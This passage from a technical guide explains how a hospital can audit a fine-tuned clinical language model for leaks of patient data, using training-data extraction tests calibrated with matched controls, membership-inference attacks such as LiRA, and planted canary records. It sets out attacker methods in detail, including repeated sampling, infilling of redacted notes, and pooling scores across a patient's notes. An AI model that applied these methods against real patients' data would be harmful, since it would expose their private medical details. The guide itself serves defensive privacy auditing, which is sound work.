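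Moore's percentages describe only the services and routes the team chose to test, so they don't give the share of all AI services that leak. Techno-Science notes that the results don't show that all providers disclose conversations. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* summarises an older study, from 2026, that is consistent with the findings about intermediaries. Of the 428 routers in that study, 400 of them free, 17 (about 4%) accessed AWS keys that the researchers had planted. Those routers were also a selected group.

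The absence of an alert is also hard to interpret, because a canary exposes a reader only if they act on it. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of trying each key he copies. If a hospital planted 20 keys and he stole them all, it would have an 82% chance (0.99^20) of receiving no alert. With 300 stolen keys, the chance falls to about 5%. A handful of canaries can therefore confirm a leak but can't rule one out, which is one reason to send prompts by the million.

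Keys and links also attract only some readers. Someone who collects passwords would use an AWS key and ignore Halvorsen's hepatitis, while an insurer's data broker might note the hepatitis, ignore the key and set off no alarm. A hospital can detect a few more readers by sending invented patient letters that contain a unique web address, for example as a link to test results, but it would still miss anyone who doesn't click.

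Prompts may also become training data, which returns them to the collection stage. Scripps News reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and that opt-out terms vary. OpenAI's setting covers only future conversations, while Meta says its setting also covers earlier ones. At Anthropic, opting out also shortens the retention of new chats from five years to 30 days. If doctors at the hospital use personal accounts because the official tool is slow, their patients' data is subject to these consumer settings.

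### An inventory to fill in

The table below needs one line for each copy of the data, so a hospital with three backups needs three lines for them. For each copy, the assessor should also enter the people and companies that can read it and its deletion date. "Not tested" and "tested, nothing found" are different results, and the second should include the size of the test.

| Copy | Write down | Test for escape | Result, date and tester |
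|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the pre-trained model | Supplier, named sources, filters applied | Ask for an audit of a random sample, with its size | |
| Hospital's own training file | Source system, query, number of patients, exclusions | Search all of it for known patterns; read a random sample | |
| Backups, logs and shared folders | Location, owner, every active link and its permissions | Try to open each from outside without logging in; read the access log | |
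| Embedding database | Embedding model, whether the original text sits beside the numbers | Invert the embeddings of invented notes; count names and diagnoses | |
| Federated updates | Smallest batch, fewest participants in a round, type of aggregation | Divide weight gradients by bias gradients; compare with real records | |
| Training runs with tools | Files the agent can read, tools it can use, permitted destinations | Try to send out an invented record; read the contents of past uploads | |
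| Prompts and responses | Every company on the route, retention terms of each | Send canaries by each route, with the settings on and off | |
| Finished model | Version, who can query it, who can download it | Extraction and membership tests | |

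## Measuring memorization by trying to extract training text

The hospital can check most rows of its inventory by opening folders or reading logs. A finished model is harder to check because it is a file of numbers, and nobody can look up Ines Halvorsen in it. To find out whether the model has memorized her discharge note, a tester has to give it part of the note and measure how readily it produces the rest.

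The test is easy to run, but its results can easily be misread. A model that completes a discharge note correctly may have memorized it or may just be good at predicting such notes.

### Prefixes, suffixes and attempts

The tester takes passages of, for example, 100 tokens from the training file and splits each into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The tester then prompts the model with the prefix and scores how well the model reproduces the real suffix. For Halvorsen's note, the prefix might end with "born 12 March 1968, has" and the suffix would start with "hepatitis C".

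With greedy scoring, the software picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prefix always leads to the same continuation. The continuation scores 1 if it matches the suffix exactly and 0 if it doesn't. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard measure in research and in the reports developers publish with new models.

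Many deployed systems don't decode greedily. They draw each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Probabilistic scoring therefore computes the chance that random drawing would produce the exact suffix. For a suffix of tokens y_1 to y_ℓ after a prefix x, this chance is a product:

Pr[suffix | x] = Pr[y_1 | x] · Pr[y_2 | x, y_1] · … · Pr[y_ℓ | x, y_1, …, y_ℓ−1]

The tester can compute this number without drawing any samples. The software gives the model the prefix and the true suffix together, finds the probability of each true token in the suffix given the true tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. This takes one pass through the model per passage, so it is practical for the hospital to score every note in its file.

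The two scores can disagree in either direction. Suppose the model gives "cirrhosis" a probability of 0.5 and "hepatitis" 0.4, and gives every correct token after "hepatitis" a probability of 1. Greedy decoding prints "cirrhosis" and scores 0, although random drawing would print "hepatitis", Halvorsen's real diagnosis, in two letters out of five. Now suppose the correct token is the most probable one at all 50 positions, with a probability of 0.87 each time. Greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix, but random drawing would do so only about once in a thousand attempts (0.87^50 is about 0.001).

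An attacker can of course try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of producing the suffix, an attacker needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For small p, the number is roughly 3/p. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits this way of counting to Hayes and colleagues, who introduced it because a single greedy query poorly represents how people use deployed systems.

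A script could send 3,000 requests in an afternoon, but the attacker would still have to recognize the true letter among thousands of others. That is hard because he can't check a diagnosis the way he could try out a password.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues did much of the early work on extraction. In 2021 they showed that someone who could only query a model could extract hundreds of training sequences word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. In 2023 they measured what makes extraction more likely. According to Luo and colleagues, extraction increased consistently with model size and with the number of times a passage occurred in the training data. Longer prompts also extracted more training text.

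Text that is repeated in the training data is easier to extract, so the hospital can't treat its notes as equally exposed. Doctors often paste text from one note into the next, so a paragraph about a chronic illness may occur in ten notes. The added risk from repetition is also the main privacy argument for removing duplicates before training. Extraction is also more likely when the prompt is longer, so an extraction rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how much of each record the model was given. The hospital should therefore test both short and long prefixes.

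The finding about size is more ambiguous. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so some of the increase could come from better guessing.

### Mistaking predictable text for memorized text

A tester who runs an extraction procedure only on training text can't know how often it would have succeeded on other text. Cooper and colleagues show the problem with a deliberately flawed procedure. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public, 50-token passages and told it to repeat each one exactly. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from after its training data ended. The model was copying its prompt, so the 70.1% figure alone would not have been evidence of memorization.

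A more serious method can also count text as memorized when it isn't. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed searching for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a model print a target sentence. The sentence counts as memorized if the string is shorter than it is. Using a somewhat relaxed version of this criterion on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token string that produced a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test isn't evidence that it did.

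Testers can easily make the same mistake with discharge notes because the notes are full of stock phrases. If they count every correct completion, they will report a leak in almost any medical model.

### Setting a threshold with matched controls

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose scoring text that the model can't have memorized, and using those scores to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence of memorization. They call such texts controls. Controls should resemble the records under test in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score, and the tester must use the same prompts and scoring for both.

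An outside researcher usually has to take controls from documents published after the model's training data ended. The hospital decides what goes into training, so it can get better controls by setting aside 999 notes at random before it starts. It should also hold back those patients' other notes, since any text pasted into them from the controls would still reach the model.

Once the tester has scored N controls, the next step is to compute a conformal p-value for each record s under test:

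p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Conformal methods are statistical methods that rely on ranks and don't require assumptions about how the scores are distributed. With 999 controls, the denominator is 1,000. If four controls score at least as high as Halvorsen's note, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none do, it is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 controls.

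The formula comes from supposing that her note was not in the training data and that the hospital picked it in the same way as the controls. Its score would then be equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of its landing in the top ten would be 10/1,000, or 1%.

To fix a false-positive rate α in advance, the tester computes K = α(N + 1), rounded down, and uses the K-th highest control score as the threshold. Here K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. A note counts as memorized only if it scores strictly above that threshold, so at most nine controls can score as high or higher.

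Suppose the tenth-highest control scores 0.000002 and Halvorsen's note scores 0.001. An attacker would need about 3,000 attempts to extract her note, but its score is 500 times the threshold, which is good evidence that the model has memorized it.

#### What the 1% covers

The 1% is an average over all the sets of controls the hospital might have drawn, and the true rate for any one set will differ somewhat. Cooper and colleagues' formula for this variation gives a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible sets of 999 controls.

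The guarantee also applies to one note at a time. If the hospital tests 10,000 notes and the model has memorized none of them, about 100 will clear the threshold anyway, so a list of notes that clear it can include some that weren't memorized. The total is easier to interpret. If 300 notes clear the threshold, that is about 200 more than predictability would explain. Keeping the whole list free of errors quickly becomes impractical. Cooper and colleagues calculate that limiting the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 candidates to 0.1% would take about five million controls.

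Poorly chosen controls can make memorization look more or less common than it is. If the controls are harder to predict than the notes under test, perhaps because they come from a ward with unusual patients, the threshold will be too low and the hospital will find memorization that isn't there. If the controls include text from the training data, the threshold will be too high and the hospital will miss real memorization. The second mistake is safer for a researcher who wants to avoid exaggerated claims, but more dangerous for a hospital.

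A few bad controls can greatly lower the measured rate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024 as controls and found that 12 of them contained older text. At the strictest setting, removing those 12 raised the measured rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Ten tokens against fifty

That experiment tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, all from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023. It used a 50-token prefix from each passage and scored both the next 10 tokens and the next 50.

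| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. Someone who tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the floor is almost zero, and the remainder comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

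After allowing for predictability, long suffixes reveal two and a half times as much memorization as short ones (last row). Without that adjustment, short suffixes appear to reveal ten times as much as long ones (first row). The model so often gives unseen 10-token suffixes a probability near 1 that a training suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. It almost never gives unseen 50-token suffixes a noticeable probability, so even one chance in 100,000 is unusual.

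Requiring a long suffix is awkward for a hospital, since the private part of a record is often short. "Hepatitis C" is only a few tokens long. Length matters mainly because long text is harder to guess, but short text can be hard to guess too. A model that hasn't seen a randomly assigned eight-digit record number has about one chance in 100 million of producing it. A tester can therefore use a short suffix if the controls are items of the same kind, because the control scores will show how easy those items are to guess.

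Calibrating against controls also helps show whether larger models memorize more or just guess better. Cooper and colleagues scored the same 50-token suffixes with three sizes of OLMo 2 and set a separate threshold for each. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of training passages that counted as memorized, after subtracting false positives, was 2.74% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 3.68% for 13 billion and 3.70% for 32 billion. Better guessing doesn't explain the increase from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but the increase from 13 to 32 billion is too small to distinguish from chance. At a looser target of 10%, the share rose clearly with each increase in size, from 15.78% to 19.82% to 23.22%.

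### Memorized text that sampling would never produce

A suffix can clear the threshold by a wide margin and still have almost no chance of appearing in an answer. Cooper and colleagues show this with whole books. They took books that had been in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. As the threshold, they used the highest score of any 50-token passage in the later book, after removing quotations from older texts. (This method has no certified false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws.)

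For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10^−21, and passages above it covered 68.5% of the book. Even a probability this small can be evidence of memorization, because it averages about 0.38 per token over 50 tokens, and no passage of Brown's new prose in the later book scored higher. The method found practically no memorization of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder that was also in the training data.

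If each attempt has a 10^−21 chance of success, an attacker would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a more realistic 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and would almost certainly appear within a stated number of attempts.

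The hospital should report both the share above the threshold, which indicates how much the model has retained, and the share within the budget, which indicates how much a persistent attacker could get today with that prompt. The second figure can rise without any change to the model, because a better prompt might make the same suffix far more probable. Attackers can also use search methods other than random sampling. Cooper and colleagues point to earlier work that used beam search, which follows many promising continuations at once, to recover some low-probability sequences with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

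### Clues in the prompt

Personal data is often predictable because the prompt contains part of the answer. For example, someone who knows the name Ines Halvorsen can guess ines.halvorsen@gmail.com without a language model. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much reported leakage is this kind of guessing.

The researchers tested three multilingual models with between 560 million and 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could check what each model had seen. They took passages from mC4 in 32 languages that contained one person's name, an email address and a phone number. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each address or number and counted a hit if that address or number appeared anywhere in the greedy continuation.

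Each prompt also received a cue score. In its basic form, the score is the length of the longest string that the prompt and the target share, divided by the length of the target. If the prompt contains "Halvorsen" and the target is halvorsen@nordby.no, the shared string has 9 of the target's 19 characters, so the score is 0.47.

The largest model produced 1.08% of the email addresses (527 hits) and 0.23% of the phone numbers (118 hits). The average cue score was 0.90 for email hits and 0.50 for email misses, and 0.85 for phone hits and 0.18 for phone misses. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. Many of the phone hits came from prompts that already contained most of the number, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

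Prompting the model with only details about the person, such as the name, worked even less well. The largest model got 0.06% of the email addresses right. Across the models, roughly 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, most of which followed the usual patterns for names. In Russian, the few correct phone numbers all came from prompts with an email address that contained the number.

The team also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. They report true-positive rates of 0.29% and 0.28% for the largest model and call the leakage negligible, but those rates correspond to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that they count as real. Some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@", but the leakage could still matter to a person whose private number was on the list.

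#### How far the result carries

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk. However, a model may have memorized an address that also happens to look like its owner's name, so excluding every hit with a high cue score also excludes some real memorization. The study partly addresses this problem. The models gave higher probabilities to addresses with stronger cues, and the pattern was much the same for addresses from the training data and addresses they had never seen, as would be expected from guessing. Controls with equally strong cues would settle more cases, because a cue that raises a training record's score would also raise the controls' scores and the threshold.

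A bigger concern for the hospital is that these results come from pre-training, where one address is a tiny part of a huge collection, while the hospital is fine-tuning on a small file, probably with several passes over it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron for five passes. Greedy decoding from prefixes then recovered 35.9% of the targeted email addresses. This rate isn't directly comparable with that of Luo and colleagues, because the models, data and scoring differ and the 35.9% figure isn't adjusted for cues. Still, a rate near 1% in a pre-trained model is weak evidence that the hospital's fine-tuned model would leak as little.

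Correct guesses also expose Halvorsen's address, so the tester should still count them. The tester should count them separately from memorized addresses, though, because removing her note from the training data wouldn't prevent correct guesses.

### Leaks without an attack

All of these tests except the request for lists give the model something specific to complete, which a doctor asking for a sample letter would not do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) distinguishes what a model can be made to reproduce from its propensity, meaning what it tends to reproduce in ordinary use.

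They tested three models with public training data: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (a version of Comma trained further on Danish and English), and OLMo 3 32B. Each model wrote 10,000 continuations in each of five settings: no prompt, one common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence from an unseen source similar to its training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. They removed any sentence that occurred in the training data, which meant discarding 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences for OLMo 3. They then searched the entire training collection for text from every continuation. The table shows how many continuations contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range across four pairings of a model with a collection.

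| Prompt | Continuations with 50 or more tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The models copied far less when prompted with ordinary sentences than with training prefixes. But with no prompt, they copied about as much as with a training prefix, or more, in three of the four pairings. OLMo 3 had the highest rate, 41.4%.

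Barmina and colleagues summarize such comparisons with a propensity score, which is the rate without an attack divided by the sum of the rates with and without one. A score of 0.5 means the attack makes no difference. OLMo 3 scores 0.82 without a prompt. Because the score is a ratio, a model that hardly ever copies anything can score high, so they recommend always reporting both rates with it.

Most of the copied text was harmless. Without a prompt, Comma mostly reproduced licenses, code and templated web pages, and 72 of the 100 OLMo 3 outputs that the researchers inspected were coding exercises or code. Such text is repeated many times on the web, but Comma also copied passages that occurred only once in its training data, which are the closest thing in this study to a single patient's note. It did so in 6.6% of its unprompted continuations and 5.1% of those that followed a training prefix.

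When the prompts were prefixes from training documents, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the continuations matched the next 50 tokens of the same document. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so a standard extraction test, which compares each output only with the text that followed its prompt in training, would have missed it. At the hospital, the start of another patient's note might lead the model to output Halvorsen's diagnosis, and the tester would record a failure to extract. The hospital should therefore search its whole training file for each output.

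The study covers any training text, not just personal data, and only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Its prompts are not a sample of what real users type. The hospital can test realistic prompts by having its own tool write several thousand letters from the kinds of requests doctors make, then searching the letters for patients' names and for long strings that match the training file.

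### What a low score leaves open

Suppose the hospital scores every note with a 50-token prefix, and no more notes clear the threshold than would be expected by chance. This is evidence that an attacker with similar fragments and methods would extract little. The model may still have memorized some notes, because the conformal test limits false alarms but not missed cases, and the prefix may fail to elicit a memorized note.

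The amount of training text extracted from a diffusion language model can depend heavily on the prompt. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while diffusion models start from text with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. Luo and colleagues gave both kinds of model only the text before an item of personal data and found that the diffusion models leaked substantially less.

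Wang and Asokan confirmed this, then tested other arrangements. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and showed them 50 tokens from each 100-token training passage. Revealing 25 tokens at each end extracted up to three times as many passages as revealing the first 50. They also considered an attacker who has a copy of the training data with only the personal details redacted. Asking the models to fill in those details recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as prompting with prefixes. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the email addresses this way, more than the 35.9% that greedy decoding had recovered from LLaMA-2-7B.

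Redacted text also helps attackers extract training data from ordinary models. An attacker can have the model suggest several diagnoses for the blank in Halvorsen's note, follow each with the rest of the note, and keep the diagnosis that makes the whole text most probable. Lukas and colleagues devised this method, and Wang and Asokan report that when they used it, LLaMA-2-7B leaked more than the diffusion models. If the hospital has ever released redacted notes, to researchers or to a court, it should also run this test with the released versions as prompts.

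## Auditing with membership tests and planted records

A membership test can detect a memorized note even when no prompt makes the model reproduce it. The tester already has Ines Halvorsen's note and only has to find out whether it was in the training file. If that is impossible, the model can't be revealing much else about her note. For this reason, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of data leakage.

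The result of a membership test can itself do harm, as the hepatitis clinic example showed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who reliably identifies a few people in a medical dataset has violated their privacy, even if he misses everyone else. Auditors also use these tests to check whether a company trained on somebody's documents, and whether a differentially private training program provides the privacy guaranteed by its proof.

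### Loss thresholds and shadow models

Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so the simplest test labels a record a member if its loss is below a threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 photographs, with another 25,000 held back as non-members. The test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the test was good only at recognizing records that had not been used.

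Predictable text is again the cause, because a note that reads "blood pressure stable, review in six months" will have a low loss in almost any clinical model.

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) proposed training a model to tell from a target model's outputs whether a record was in the target's training data. The attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains several "shadow models" of the same kind on parts of it. He knows which records went into each shadow model, so he can query it with those records and with others, and label the outputs "in" or "out". He trains a further model to tell the two apart, then applies it to the target's outputs.

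This extra work improved results less than one might expect. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom and colleagues reported that a simple threshold came surprisingly close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Jayaraman and colleagues ran the attack on one dataset and found that only about 67% of the records it labeled as members were correctly labeled.

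### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues kept the shadow models but used them to set a separate standard for each record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, trains many models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models have seen Halvorsen's note and half haven't. The attacker computes the loss on her note in every model, which gives him two groups of losses, and fits a bell curve to each. If ℓ is the loss on her note in the model under attack, the ratio is

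Λ = p(ℓ | μ_in, σ_in) / p(ℓ | μ_out, σ_out)

Here p(ℓ | μ, σ) is the height at ℓ of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The top line describes models trained with the note and the bottom line models trained without it. The attacker declares the note a member if Λ is above a threshold, which he chooses to get the false-positive rate he wants. According to a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the same loss can do better at a given false-positive rate, provided the curves are accurate. (For image classifiers Carlini and colleagues replaced the loss with log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class, because those values fit a bell curve better.)

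Suppose the average loss per token on Halvorsen's note is 1.8 in models trained on it and 2.4 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The hospital's model has a loss of 1.9 on the note. Then Λ = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e^3, or about 20, so the observed loss is about 20 times as likely if the note was in the training data. A routine blood-pressure note might average 1.16 with training and 1.20 without, with the same standard deviation, and have a loss of 1.10 in the hospital's model. Its ratio is only 1.08. A loss threshold would pick the routine note as the likelier member because its loss is lower, even though that loss is almost no evidence that the note was in the training data.

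The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every record in the dataset, but still has to train them. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their experiments. They also describe an "offline" version that needs less computation. It trains only models without the target record and tests whether the observed confidence is unusually high for a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most 20% fewer members than the full version with the same number of shadow models.

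### Why average accuracy misleads

On the photographs, LiRA was modestly more accurate overall than the loss threshold, at 63.8% against 59.4%. Its advantage was clearer at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where it correctly identified 8.4% of the members and the loss threshold identified practically none.

Carlini and colleagues explain the discrepancy with two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and flips a coin for the rest, so it is right 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 50.05% of the time. The second has the same average accuracy, but its probability of being right is 50.05% for every person. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the first attack identifies ten people with certainty, while the second gives an attacker no useful information about anyone.

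They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members that the test correctly identifies, at a very low false-positive rate. How far a positive result can be trusted also depends on how many of the people tested are members. Suppose an insurer has medical letters about 10,000 people, and the letters about 20 of them were in the clinic's training file. With a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA would flag about two of the 20 and about ten of the others. Most of the people flagged would be wrongly taken for hepatitis patients, which could harm them as well.

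### The dispute over language models

Several papers reported that membership tests worked well on large language models. They usually treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. They reported most results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5.

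In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. The best result on Wikipedia articles was 0.579.

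They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members, and the best AUC rose to 0.796 on the same model. The newer articles shared fewer phrases with the training data, so the attacks were partly detecting the age of the text. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Das and colleagues showed the same problem in WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

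Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using models whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data along with copies saved during training. They test a saved copy, counting text it had already trained on as members and text that came later in the order as non-members. Word-counting classifiers then do no better than chance at telling the two apart, and neither do any of the six attacks they tried on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

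#### Stronger attacks

None of these experiments used LiRA, because training even one extra language model is expensive. The attacks might have failed because they were weak, or because the models leaked little about their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a web collection, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

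LiRA clearly beat guessing, so attack strength was part of the explanation, but it still wasn't very good. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and larger models weren't consistently easier to attack. Further passes made the attack considerably more effective, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

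That last result matters for the hospital, which fine-tunes on a small file, probably in several passes. Duan and colleagues also found that attacks worked better with more passes. Their near-chance results for pre-training are therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned clinical model is safe.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as the most likely members. Of these, 713 were members, but none could realistically be extracted, since even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A hospital that ran only extraction tests would have missed this membership leak.

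#### What one exposure leaves behind

The cleanest evidence so far about single documents comes from an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI had published everything needed to repeat the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated that stage of training, and their only change was to replace some of the original text with the chosen documents. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as the reference.

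In 4,832 of these pairs, neither document had been in the training data before, and the chosen one was inserted only once. The test statistic was how much more probable a document was under the new model than under the reference. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of these pairs, so a single exposure usually has a measurable effect. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% after adjusting for the noise in each document's score. Documents vary so much in how they respond to training that the average effect is rarely enough to identify a particular inserted document. A real attacker would also not have such a well-matched reference, and without any reference the best attack had an AUC of 0.566.

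The averages hide large differences between kinds of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind, they caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Like the StackExchange posts, discharge notes are short and often formulaic, so the rate for them may be closer to 52%, but the study didn't test them.

Repetition made detection much easier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs. After the further training that turns the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

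#### Testing a whole collection

Each document leaves only a faint trace, so testers get a stronger signal by combining many. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these attacks work on language models only when the tester combines several documents. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model had trained on the collection. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the publicly available model from just before the final stage.

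A hospital could use a test like this to find out whether a supplier had trained on its notes without permission, but the comparison notes must come from the same source. Banaei and colleagues found that training on scientific papers also raised the probability the model gave to similar papers they had never inserted, and this effect was larger than the effect of being inserted. When they compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Notes from another hospital would be a similarly risky comparison, so the hospital should again use notes that it withheld at random.

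If Halvorsen has ten notes in the file, an attacker who holds all ten can also pool their scores. In the experiment, pooling ten independently chosen documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.949. One patient's notes resemble each other, so pooling them would probably raise it less.

All these tests can also miss near-copies of training text. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token at random in training documents, the attacks usually classified the results as non-members. That classification is literally correct, since the altered text was never in the training data. But a copy of Halvorsen's note with one word changed discloses as much about her as the original, so a tester shouldn't take a "no" for a slightly different version to mean that the original wasn't in the training data.

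### Planted records

Testers can avoid having to find comparable non-members by making up the records themselves. Carlini, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), and used the method on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They inserted canaries, made-up records with the same format but random values, into the training data. They then measured how much more probability the trained model assigned to the planted values than to the alternatives.

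The hospital could invent a patient, Teodor Quill, and add the sentence "Teodor Quill's locker code is 482913", with six digits drawn at random. After training, the tester computes the probability of the sentence with each of the million possible codes and ranks them. The measure is called exposure:

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true value)

If the true code ranks first among a million, its exposure is 19.93 − 0 = 19.93, the highest possible value. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10, and if it ranks 500,000th, the exposure is 1. Each halving of the rank adds one point of exposure.

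Because the code is random, a model that has learned nothing about it is equally likely to rank it anywhere, so the chance of an exposure of 10 or more is about 1 in 1,000. An exposure of 10 is therefore good evidence of memorization, even though an attacker would have to try up to 1,000 codes to find the right one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the ranking on fine-tuned models for this reason, to detect slight increases in the code's probability when the code never appears in the generated text.

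Exposure depends on the number of candidates, so a tester can't compare scores for different formats. With 30 plausible illnesses, the maximum is log2(30), or 4.9, and the planted one would rank first by luck once in 30 times. A single planted diagnosis therefore proves little, but a few dozen can show a pattern. The planted values must also be random, because a model may rank a code that someone made up, such as 123456, highly without having memorized it.

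A canary is deliberately odd, and models tend to memorize odd text more readily than routine text. High exposure shows that the model can retain a unique string repeated as often as the canary was, but it doesn't measure the share of real notes that have leaked. It would be sensible to plant some canaries once and others in four or ten notes, because details in real patients' charts also recur, and to write most of them in the ward's ordinary style. The hospital should also keep a list of its invented patients so that staff don't mistake them for real ones.

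### Putting a lower bound on ε

Exposure measures memorization but doesn't show whether training was as private as a developer claims. If the developer claims a value of ε, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, a membership test can check that claim directly.

Take "the test flags the canary" as the outcome. Its probability is the true-positive rate (TPR) when the canary was in the training data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) when it wasn't. Differential privacy then requires

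TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

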